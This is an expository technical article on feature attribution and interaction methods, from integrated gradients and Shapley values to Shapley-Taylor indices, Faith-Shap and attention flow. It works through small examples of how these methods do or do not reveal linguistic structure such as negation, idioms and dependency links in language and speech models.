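# Feature attribution and linguistic structure in text and speech models

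## Importance scores and the linguistic structures they are compared with

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input (a word, a concept, a slice of audio) a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. Researchers call the parts features and the numbers attributions. They use attributions to debug models and, in work on language and speech, to find out whether a network handles its input in ways a linguist would recognise.

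Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a network to classify questions by answer type. For "how many townships have a population above 50?", the network predicted the class "numeric", and the attributions divided that prediction among the words of the question. Across the test questions, the scores largely agreed with handwritten rules for this task, in which "how many" indicates a numeric answer. The scores also showed that the network had learned an unwanted correlation between the name "charles" and yes-or-no questions, as in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?"

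Most of these methods are additive. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines an additive explanation as a simple linear model that approximates the original model's output by adding a constant and one score for each feature that is present. LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's behaviour around one input, has this form, as do DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output backwards through the network. Because neural networks are rarely linear, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes attributions as "a kind of forced linearization" of the function the model computes.

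### Taking a word away

To know what a word contributed, a researcher needs to know what the model would have done without it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing methods use this idea but differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results as a score.

A network that expects an eight-word question usually cannot process only three of the words with gaps between them. To remove features, the researcher therefore has to define a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when it receives only the features in the set S. If N is the set of all features, v(N) is the ordinary prediction and v(∅) is the output when every feature is removed. Whatever replaces the removed features is called the baseline.

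A fixed baseline puts the same neutral filler in every hole:

v(S) = f(features in S from the input, all others from the baseline)

For text, the filler may be a vector of zeros in place of the word's embedding (the list of numbers by which the model represents a word), or the padding token used to even out the lengths of inputs. For audio, it may be silence. Fixed baselines take little computation, but the choice of a neutral value can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show this with a linear model that has gender among its inputs. If the data code men as 0, a zero baseline gives a man's gender a score of 0. Recoding men as 1 and adjusting the model's weights to match changes the score to −10, although the person and the prediction are the same. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the zero vector is not a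 valid text input, but defend it on the ground that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that a model may behave erratically on input so unlike its training data, in which case the score reflects the erratic behaviour.

The alternative is to fill the holes with sampled words and average the output over many samples. The sampler can ignore the words that remain:

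v(S) = average of f over replacements drawn from the data at large

or it can take them into account:

v(S) = average of f over replacements drawn from the data, given the words in S

If the last word of "good morning ladies and gentlemen" is removed, a sampler that ignores the context may fill the gap with "townships". A sampler that uses the context will usually put "gentlemen" back, so the model's output hardly changes and the word seems unimportant even if the model relies on it heavily.

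The context-sensitive version can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. The input is x = 5, y = 5, a rare combination in the data and the only one in which either feature equals 5. The output is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Because x = 5 implies y = 5 in this data, the method divides the difference of 22.5 equally between the two features, and x receives 11.25. Chen and colleagues consider both versions useful, because sampling without regard to context describes the function that the model computes, while sampling in context describes which features carry information about the output.

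The second kind of sampling is also much harder, because it requires the true distribution of the missing features given every possible set of remaining ones, which nobody has. Few people in a dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, as Chen and colleagues point out, and matching examples become rarer with each additional feature that is kept. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attempts to estimate this distribution for tabular data. For text, a language model trained to fill in hidden words can supply the replacements. Terminology varies between papers. Sampling without regard to context is called "marginal" or "interventional", and sampling with regard to it is called "conditional" or "observational", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a baseline that follows a causal model of the data.

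### Leave-one-out and gradients

Once v is fixed, the simplest score for feature i is the drop in output when that feature alone disappears:

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Leave-one-out takes one run of the model on the full input, plus one run per feature. It fails when the input is redundant. Suppose a review calls a film "dull" and "boring", and either word is enough for the label "negative". Then v is 1 with one or both of the words and 0 with neither. Removing "dull" leaves v at 1 because "boring" is still there, so the score of "dull" is 1 − 1 = 0. The score of "boring" is 0 for the same reason, so both words are scored as irrelevant even though they determined the label. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, raise this problem with leave-one-out and note that BERT-family language models are redundant enough to tolerate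 some missing embeddings.

Scoring a word by its effect alone, as v({i}), has the opposite weakness because it ignores context. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) illustrates this with a film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." "Heartwarming" is praise on its own, but the "not" before it turns it into a complaint.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly, without removing the feature. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. A deep network has no single weight per feature, so the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to the feature) replaces the weight, and the score is gradient times input. A word's embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so researchers commonly sum the products over the dimensions.

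A slope is local, so it can be zero even where the feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

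Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the slopes along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the flat example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. The scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Between 20 and 300 points usually brought the total score within 5 per cent of f(x) − f(x′), but a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

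A product of two features shows why completeness is useful. Let f = x₁·x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, so that the output rises from 0 to 1 only if both features are present. The slope with respect to each feature equals the other feature, which is 1 at the input, so gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1. These scores sum to 2, twice the change in output they are supposed to explain. Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input, where both features equal α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to each feature is then α, which integrates to 1/2, so each feature gets a score of 1/2 and the scores sum to 1.

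The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of conditions that single out integrated gradients.

### The Shapley value

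The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in the early 1950s as a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Applied to a model, the features are the players, v(S) is what the players in S earn together, and v(N) − v(∅) is the sum to divide. The features join one at a time in a random order, and each one receives the change in v at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders of the n features. Because many orders put the same set S ahead of feature i, the average can also run over sets:

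φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the review with "dull" and "boring" there are only two orders. In each, the word that comes first raises v from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each word's average contribution is 1/2.

The Shapley value is justified as the only rule that meets four conditions. A null player, meaning a feature that never changes v whichever features it joins, must get 0. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them. Additivity requires a feature's score for the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of its scores for each. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat efficiency as an extra, but it is needed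 for uniqueness, because leave-one-out scores also meet the first three conditions. In the "dull" and "boring" example, those scores sum to 0, while efficiency requires 1. Symmetry is also needed, although Lundberg and Lee, who derived uniqueness from a different set of properties, dropped it as redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample using the product of three features, each equal to 1. A rule that always adds the features in one fixed order meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions but gives all the credit to the last feature.

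The Shapley value is unique only for a given value function v. Researchers who replace missing features differently have different value functions and can get different attributions, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi say the uniqueness result does not settle which attribution to use. Even with the same baseline, the Shapley value and integrated gradients can differ. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ determines the minimum. The Shapley value attributes 1/2 to each input, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

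The exact calculation needs v for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The eight words about townships would take 256 runs of the model, and a passage of 50 tokens would take about 1.1 quadrillion. Researchers therefore estimate the scores by sampling. They shuffle the features, start from the baseline, put the features back one by one in the shuffled order, record the change in output at each step, and average each feature's changes over many shuffles. For 50 tokens and 100 shuffles, this takes about 5,000 runs. Chen and colleagues list as advantages that the estimate is right on average, that each run helps score two features next to each other in the shuffled order, and that the scores sum to exactly v(N) − v(∅), because the changes in every shuffle do. The estimates are noisy, however, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky caution that the guaranteed bounds on the error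 can be quite loose.

For a linear function with a fixed baseline of zero, all four methods return the same thing, weight times value. They disagree once features combine. The expression x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ equals 1 when either or both features are 1, so it can stand for the two redundant words and lets gradients join the comparison:

| Method | Either word suffices | Both words needed (x₁·x₂) |
|---|---|---|
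| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The two methods whose scores add up to the correct total give the same pair of scores for "either" and for "both". Leave-one-out and gradient times input give different scores for the two cases, but their scores add up to the wrong total in each.

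### Trees, idioms and speech sounds

Researchers mostly compare these scores with basic structures from grammar and phonetics. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to its head, the word it belongs to, as an adjective belongs to its noun or a subject to its verb. In "The dog that chased cats barks", "dog" is the subject of "barks", so one link joins them although three words stand between them. "Cats" is next to "barks" but three links away, through "chased" and "dog". The number of links on the path between two words is their syntactic distance, which Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) use in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, an earlier version of *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2025). Sentences like this one help distinguish grammatical links from closeness in the sentence, because a model that used only neighbouring words would link "barks"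 to "cats".

A multiword expression is a group of words that functions as a unit. Many are idioms, such as "kick the bucket", which means "to die". A reader or model that simply combined the meanings of the individual words would misinterpret such an idiom.

In speech, the corresponding units are sounds. A phoneme is a sound category of a language, such as the English t, and a phone is the sound a speaker produces. The t of "top" comes with a puff of air and the t of "stop" does not, so they are two phones of one phoneme. Much of this variation comes from coarticulation, the overlap of neighbouring sounds in the movements of the mouth. Speakers round their lips during the s of "soon" to prepare for the vowel, but not during the s of "seen". Singhvi and colleagues note from the phonetic literature that vowels depend especially heavily on their surroundings, because the consonants on either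 side largely determine the position of the tongue and lips. A short slice of a vowel may be hard to identify without the sounds around it.

Scores can be compared with a tree only if both refer to the same units. A parser, the program that draws the tree, divides a sentence into words. Most language models divide it into tokens, and a token is often only a piece of a word. "Heartwarming", for example, might become "heart", "warm" and "ing". The tree has a single node for the whole word, so a score for "warm" has no place in it. Singhvi and colleagues handle such mismatches by assigning a syntactic distance of zero to overlapping tokens. To get a score for a word, a researcher can add up the scores of its pieces or remove all the pieces together, and the choice affects the result. Suppose again that the output is 1 only when two words are both present. Scored as whole words, each has a Shapley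 value of 1/2. If the model's vocabulary splits the first word into two tokens and the output needs both, each of the three tokens has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding up the pieces then gives 2/3 to the first word and 1/3 to the second, only because the first word was split. Audio must also be matched to linguistic units, and the boundaries between phonemes are uncertain because the vocal tract moves continuously from one to the next.

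### From scores to structure

A dependency link connects two words and an idiom involves several, but an attribution score belongs to one feature, so a list of scores may not show how a model uses these structures. High scores on "kick" and "bucket" would be equally consistent with a model that has learned the idiom and one that responds to each word separately. The table above shows that even exact Shapley values can be the same for quite different ways of combining two words.

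Agreement with grammar is also weak evidence because an explanation can look plausible to a researcher without being faithful to what the model computes, a distinction made by Jumelet and Zuidema. Scores that pick out the words a linguist would pick are plausible by construction, but they may not be faithful. This is hard to test. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to formal conditions because they could not think of an experiment that separated the model's mistakes from those of the attribution method or the side effects of altering the input. Completeness and the other conditions rule out some of the method's mistakes, but they do not reveal how features interact, which the same paper lists as an open question.

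## What one score per input leaves out

In a film review, "never" and "fails" are both discouraging, but "never fails" is praise. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 with neither word, −1 with "never" alone, −2 with "fails" alone and 2 with both. Adding "never" first changes the output by −1. Adding it after "fails" has been added raises the output from −2 to 2, a change of 4. The Shapley value of "never" is the average of these changes, 1.5. Adding "fails" changes the output by −2 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

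Now suppose another model adds 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails", whatever else is in the sentence. It also outputs 2 for the phrase, and its Shapley values are also 1.5 and 0.5. A researcher who sees only the scores cannot tell which model has learned that "never" reverses "fails".

### Interactions and their signs

The pairwise interaction of features i and j is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not add up to:

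interaction of i and j = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

Here v(ij) means v({i, j}). The formula adds v(∅) because subtracting v(i) and v(j) removes the baseline output twice, while v(ij) includes it only once. In the model that has learned the phrase, the interaction is 2 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 5. In the model that only adds, it is 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. The interaction also measures how much one word changes the effect of the other. "Never" contributes 4 when "fails" is present and −1 when it is absent, a difference of 5. Group ablation methods such as Archipelago measure the importance of the whole phrase, v(ij) − v(∅), which is 2 in both models.

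Words that have an effect only in combination have a positive interaction. If the output is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Redundant words have a negative interaction. If either "dull" or "boring" is enough for the label "negative", their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

This rule assumes that the words raise the output. If the same model instead scores how positive the review is, "dull" and "boring" might each lower the output from 0 to −1, and both together might also lower it to −1. The interaction is then −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1, although the words are as redundant as before. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, found this pattern in a model of house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the single effects were negative and the interactions positive, because most of the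 influential features could substitute for one another. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found it in a sentiment model, where several negative adjectives for the same noun interacted positively because each additional adjective made less difference. A positive interaction between two words therefore shows that they work together only if their separate effects are also positive.

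### A coefficient for every group

An idiom can have more than two words, so researchers also need the joint effect of larger groups. The Möbius coefficient of a group S extends the subtraction to any size:

a(S) = Σ over all T within S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For one feature, the coefficient is v(i) − v(∅), and for two, it is the pairwise interaction. For three, it is the output for all three features, minus the outputs for the three pairs, plus the outputs for the three single features, minus v(∅). This isolates the effect that appears only when all three are present. Economists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi.

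The coefficients describe the game completely, because v(S) is the sum of the coefficients of all the groups within S, including the empty one. For "never fails" they are −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 5 for the pair, which add up to the output of 2. (Fourier coefficients are another complete description of the same game.)

The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the members of its group:

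φᵢ = Σ over all S containing i of a(S) / |S|

This follows from the four conditions that uniquely determine the Shapley value. In a game whose value is 1 if every feature in S is present and 0 otherwise, features outside S never change the result, so they get 0. The members of S are interchangeable and their scores must sum to 1, so each gets 1/|S|. Every game is a weighted sum of these games, with the Möbius coefficients as weights, and the Shapley value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the Shapley values. "Never" therefore gets −1 + 5/2 = 1.5, and "fails" gets −2 + 5/2 = 0.5.

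We cannot recover the Möbius coefficients from the Shapley values alone, because a sentence of eight words has 255 coefficients, not counting the empty set's, and only eight Shapley values. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point where all three features equal 1. Every Shapley value is 1 in both, because the pair's coefficient of 2 in the second function is split equally between x₂ and x₃. But raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first function's output and 2 to the second's.

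Interactions can reduce a feature's score to 0. Another example from the same paper is an admissions algorithm that computes g + d − 2gd and admits applicants with a positive result. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for other applicants, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. In the department with d = 1, the algorithm admits men with a result of 2 and rejects women with a result of 0. If g and d average 0 in the data and vary independently, a rejected woman's gender and department each contribute 1 on their own, and their interaction contributes −2, which is split equally between them. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, so gender's score would not reveal the discrimination to someone checking for it.

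### Two ways to average an interaction

In a longer sentence, the interaction of two words can depend on which other words are present. If T is the set of other features present, the interaction in that context is

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

In a majority vote of three features, the output is 1 when at least two are present, and the interaction between any two depends on the third. When the third is absent, the output is 1 only if both of the others are present, so their interaction is 1. When the third is present, either of the others is enough, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. To report a single number for the pair, a researcher has to average over contexts, and there is more than one way to do so.

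The Shapley interaction index comes from cooperative game theory, where Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens generalised it from pairs to larger groups in 1999. To compute it for a pair, one fuses the two features into a single player, shuffles all the players and evaluates δᵢⱼ on the features that come before the fused pair. The index is the average over all orders:

Σ over all T without i and j of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × δᵢⱼ(T)

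The Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII) of Dhamdhere and colleagues keeps features i and j separate. It shuffles all n features individually and evaluates δᵢⱼ on those that come before both i and j.

The Shapley interaction index and STII differ for a game that outputs 1 only if all three of its features are present. The interaction of any pair is 1 if the third feature is already present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one player, so the third feature comes first in half of the orders and each pair scores 1/2. STII keeps the features separate, so the third feature comes first in a third of the orders and each pair scores 1/3. The three pairs sum to 3/2 under the Shapley interaction index and to 1, the output, under STII. The STII scores sum to the output because exactly one pair comes last in any order, and only that pair receives credit.

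In its general form, STII has a maximum group size k, which the researcher chooses. Smaller groups receive their Möbius coefficients, and groups of exactly k features receive an average over contexts:

STII(S) = a(S), if |S| < k

STII(S) = (k/n) × Σ over all T without members of S of δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), if |S| = k

Here δ_S extends δᵢⱼ to groups of any size, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| features from n − 1. STII divides the Möbius coefficient of every group larger than k equally among its subgroups of size k. With k = 1, the subgroups are single features, and STII is the Shapley value. With k = 2, STII splits the effect of a three-word idiom among its three pairs of words. A larger k separates such effects from pairwise ones but makes the explanation longer. The name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point.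 Groups smaller than k correspond to the terms of the series at the baseline, and groups of size k correspond to its remainder.

STII is the only index that meets extended versions of the Shapley conditions and one more, which keeps a pure interaction within a large group from being credited to groups smaller than k. Shapley interaction indices need not sum to the output, but they satisfy a recursive rule. The index for i and j is the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. In the three-feature game, these values are 1/2 and 0, so the index of 1/2 is how much j's presence raises i's Shapley value, even though the pairs do not add up to the output. Janizek and colleagues consider the choice between the recursive rule and the correct total subjective.

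Dhamdhere and colleagues use the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ to argue that scores should add up to the correct total. STII gives 1 to each feature and c/3 to each pair, while the Shapley interaction index gives c/2 to each pair. Subtracting half of the index's pairwise terms from the Shapley value of 1 + c/3 leaves each feature with 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6, although each feature adds 1 on its own. The paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its formula. For a product of n features, the pairs sum to n/2 under the Shapley interaction index, so the overstatement grows with n. In the majority vote of three, the same index averages 1 and −1 to give every pair 0, while STII gives each pair 1/3.

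The paper also applied STII to a network trained on film reviews. The negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" had an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in output. Computing STII for all the words would have taken too many runs, so the researchers used integrated gradients to select a few influential words and looked for interactions only among those. This shortcut can miss the words whose interactions matter most. In the admissions example, gender and department both score 0, so neither would be selected and their interaction would go undetected.

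Interaction scores also depend on what replaces missing features. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that when the replacements depend on the context, STII can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, a weakness it shares with the Shapley value.

### Second derivatives

Gradient methods can measure the interaction between two features with the second derivative, which is the rate at which the slope for one feature changes as the other feature changes. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. For f = x₁·x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which increases by 1 when x₂ increases by 1, so the Hessian entry for the pair is 1. For f = x₁ + x₂, the entry is 0 because the slope with respect to x₁ doesn't depend on x₂.

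Like a gradient, the Hessian describes the function only near one input, and it can be zero where the output has levelled off. A network built from ReLU units consists of linear pieces joined at bends, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the bends, where they do not exist. The Hessian would therefore show no interactions in such a network, however strongly its inputs combined.

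Janizek and colleagues solve the first problem by applying integrated gradients twice. The integrated-gradients score of feature i is itself a function of the whole input, so the method can also attribute that score to each feature j. For two different features, the resulting Integrated Hessian is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × [∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ

The remaining term, Γᵢᵢ, is the part of feature i's score that its interactions do not account for. All the terms add up to f(x) − f(x′), with each pair counted in both orders. Before computing the explanation for a ReLU network, the researchers replace each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which requires no retraining.

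For the product x₁·x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives each input half of the product. Applying the method again to x₁'s half splits it equally, giving 1/4 to x₁ alone and 1/4 to its interaction with x₂. The half that belongs to x₂ splits the same way. The four terms sum to 1, but half of that total is assigned to single features, even though neither has any effect without the other. The Möbius coefficients are 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair.

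In the "never fails" game, this can reverse a sign. The function −x₁ − 2x₂ + 5x₁x₂ gives the same four outputs when its inputs are 0 or 1. Its Integrated Hessian for the pair is 1.25 in each order, which leaves "never" with a single-feature term of 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, even though "never" on its own lowers the output by 1. Researchers who use Integrated Hessians should therefore read the pairwise terms as evidence of interaction, but should not read a single-feature term as the effect of that word alone.

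Janizek and colleagues used pairwise interactions to compare two sentiment models on a real sentence, "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, and its main interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad", were negative. These interactions help to explain why only DistilBERT handled the negation.

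Integrated Hessians are also practical for long inputs. In a test with 500 features and 1,000 inputs, the researchers estimated that even a rough sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours. They also planted known interactions in artificial data and measured how fast a retrained model got worse as they removed the interactions each method ranked highest. They report in the text that Integrated Hessians beat every other method, but in the caption to their main plot they exclude the sampled Shapley interaction index from that claim.

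### Measuring what an additive summary misses

Instead of scoring each interaction, a researcher can ask how badly a list of single scores fits the game. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the fact that Shapley values are the best additive fit to any game, under a particular weighting. For every set S, the sum of the scores in S serves as a prediction of v(S). The Shapley values minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, provided that the predictions are exact for the empty set and the full set. The weight of any other set is proportional to

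(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

For "never fails", the additive prediction is 1.5 for "never" alone and 0.5 for "fails" alone, but the true outputs are −1 and −2. Both predictions are too high by 2.5, which is half of the interaction.

Kumar and colleagues use Shapley residuals to warn of the misfit for each feature. Some of the same researchers had already argued, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), that using Shapley values to measure importance causes mathematical problems. To compute a residual, Kumar and colleagues draw the game as a cube with one corner for each set of features. Each edge represents adding one feature and is labeled with the resulting change in output. For "never fails" the cube is a square, and its two edges for "never" are labeled −1 and 4. If the game were additive, these two numbers would be the same.

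The algorithm keeps the values on one feature's edges, sets the values on all other edges to 0 and finds the game whose edge values are closest to this pattern. That game's output for the full set is the feature's Shapley value, and the remaining difference on the edges is the residual. For "never", the closest game differs from the pattern by 1.25 on each of the four edges, so the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of squares) is 2.5. The length is also 2.5 for "fails", but it is 0 for both words in the additive game with the same Shapley values.

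Residuals can also be computed for groups of features. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residual of x₁ is zero and those of x₂ and x₃ are not, but the residual of the pair x₂ and x₃ is zero, so these two features interact only with each other. The length of a residual is never negative, so it cannot distinguish words that have an effect only together from words that are redundant. Calculating a residual exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the features, which limits the calculation to short inputs or a small number of larger units.

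Tsai and colleagues improve the fit instead. Their index, Faith-Shap, adds a term for every group up to a chosen size and fits all the terms together, with the same weights as for the Shapley value. It also sums to the output. With groups of up to two features, the methods divide the three-feature game as follows:

| Index | Each feature alone | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
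| STII | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians, for x₁x₂x₃ | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first row uses the Shapley values for single features, and the pairs in the third row combine both orders. Faith-Shap assigns −1/6 to a feature that does nothing on its own, which looks odd but improves the overall fit. The true output is 0 for either one or two features. Faith-Shap's terms predict −1/6 for one feature and 1/6 for two, while STII's predict 0 and 1/3. Faith-Shap's total squared error is therefore half of STII's, although STII is exactly right about single features.

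STII and Faith-Shap differ in how much single-feature outputs count. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people, any of whom earns nothing working alone. A group of two or more earns 1 per member, minus 0.2 for every pair, because people get in each other's way. All 11 together therefore earn 11 − 11 = 0. STII gives each person 0, since a person alone earns nothing, and the total of 0 leaves nothing to divide among the pairs. All its scores are 0, even though every group of two to ten people earns money. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which is close to the 1 and −0.2 used in the example but far from the 0 that a person earns alone. In a language model, a single feature is one word surrounded by blanks or padding. The model may behave erratically on such inputs, which is a reason not to let them determine the single-word scores.

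Tsai and colleagues tried Faith-Shap on a BERT model that classified the first two sentences of film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" had negative scores on their own but an interaction of 0.818. In a sentence about the "only good element" of a film, "only" and "good" had positive scores but an interaction of −0.375. STII and the Shapley interaction index picked out similar pairs, so the choice of index mattered less for finding interacting words in this model than the toy games suggest. On 15-word reviews, Faith-Shap reached a set accuracy after about 890 runs of the model, compared with 2,780 for STII and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. They fitted Faith-Shap with a penalty that favours few nonzero terms, so the difference may be smaller in models where many words interact.

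### Do Shapley values assume linearity?

The definition of Shapley values does not assume a linear model, although some critics object that it does. Every game has Shapley values, however its features combine, and those values include a share of every interaction. The objection may come partly from the additivity condition, which some papers call linearity. That condition concerns the sum of two games, both of which can be highly nonlinear.

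A list of Shapley values can reproduce v(S) for every set S of features only if the game is additive, meaning that each feature contributes the same amount whichever others are present. A nonlinear model can also produce an additive game. For example, the features in x₁² + x₂² do not interact when the baseline is fixed, so the Shapley values describe the game completely.

A linear model, conversely, can produce a game that is not additive. Kumar and colleagues use the model x₁ + 3x₂, where both inputs equal 1 and the features have a mean of 0 and a correlation of α. If missing features are filled in from context, x₁ alone gives an output of 1 + 3α, because its value helps to predict x₂, and x₂ alone gives 3 + α. Both together give 4, so the interaction is −4α. The Shapley values are 1 + α and 3 − α instead of the model's weights of 1 and 3. The value function turns the correlation between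 the features into an interaction, although the model only adds. Before attributing an interaction between words to the model, a researcher therefore has to rule out that it comes from the way the missing words were replaced.

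## Attention flow as a Shapley value

Transformers, the networks behind BERT, GPT-2 and most other current language models, compute a new vector for every position in the sentence at each layer. This vector is based on a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights, called attention weights, are positive and sum to 1. A position "attends" to another if it gives it a high weight. Attention weights look like attributions, and reading them takes no extra runs of the model, so researchers have often used them to explain predictions.

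Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked which scores commonly used in language research are Shapley values and so have the guarantees that Shapley values provide. They concluded that attention flow, which is calculated from attention weights, is a Shapley value, but that attention weights themselves and leave-one-out scores are not.

### Tracing attention back to the words

Above the first layer, the vector at a position already mixes information from several words, so a high weight on the position of "never" may have little to do with the word "never". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input. Both treat the transformer as a graph with a node for each position in each layer and an edge for each attention weight. A layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, in units called attention heads, and Abnar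 and Zuidema average over them. Each layer also adds its input to its output, through a shortcut called a residual connection. To allow for this, they mix the attention weights with a link from each position to itself:

A = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity matrix

Suppose a two-layer model reads "it never fails" and makes its prediction from the position of "it". In the second layer, this position attends only to "never". In the first layer, "it" attends only to itself and "never" attends only to "fails". After the correction, these edges lead to the prediction:

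| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Input "it" | Middle "it" | 1 |
| Input "never" | Middle "never" | 0.5 |
| Input "fails" | Middle "never" | 0.5 |
| Middle "it" | Prediction | 0.5 |
| Middle "never" | Prediction | 0.5 |

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path from a word to the prediction and adds up the products. "It" gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and "never" and "fails" get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each.

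Attention flow treats the attention weights as capacities and finds the largest amount that can flow from a word to the prediction. The edge with the smallest capacity limits the flow along a path, so the maximum flow from each word on its own is 0.5. When all three words are sources at once, the flows from "never" and "fails" both use the edge from the middle "never" to the prediction. Together they can total 0.5, and any division of that amount between the two words gives a maximum flow.

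| Score | "it" | "never" | "fails" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected attention, last layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rollout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Flow, one word at a time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Flow, all words at once | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | remainder of 0.5 | 1 |

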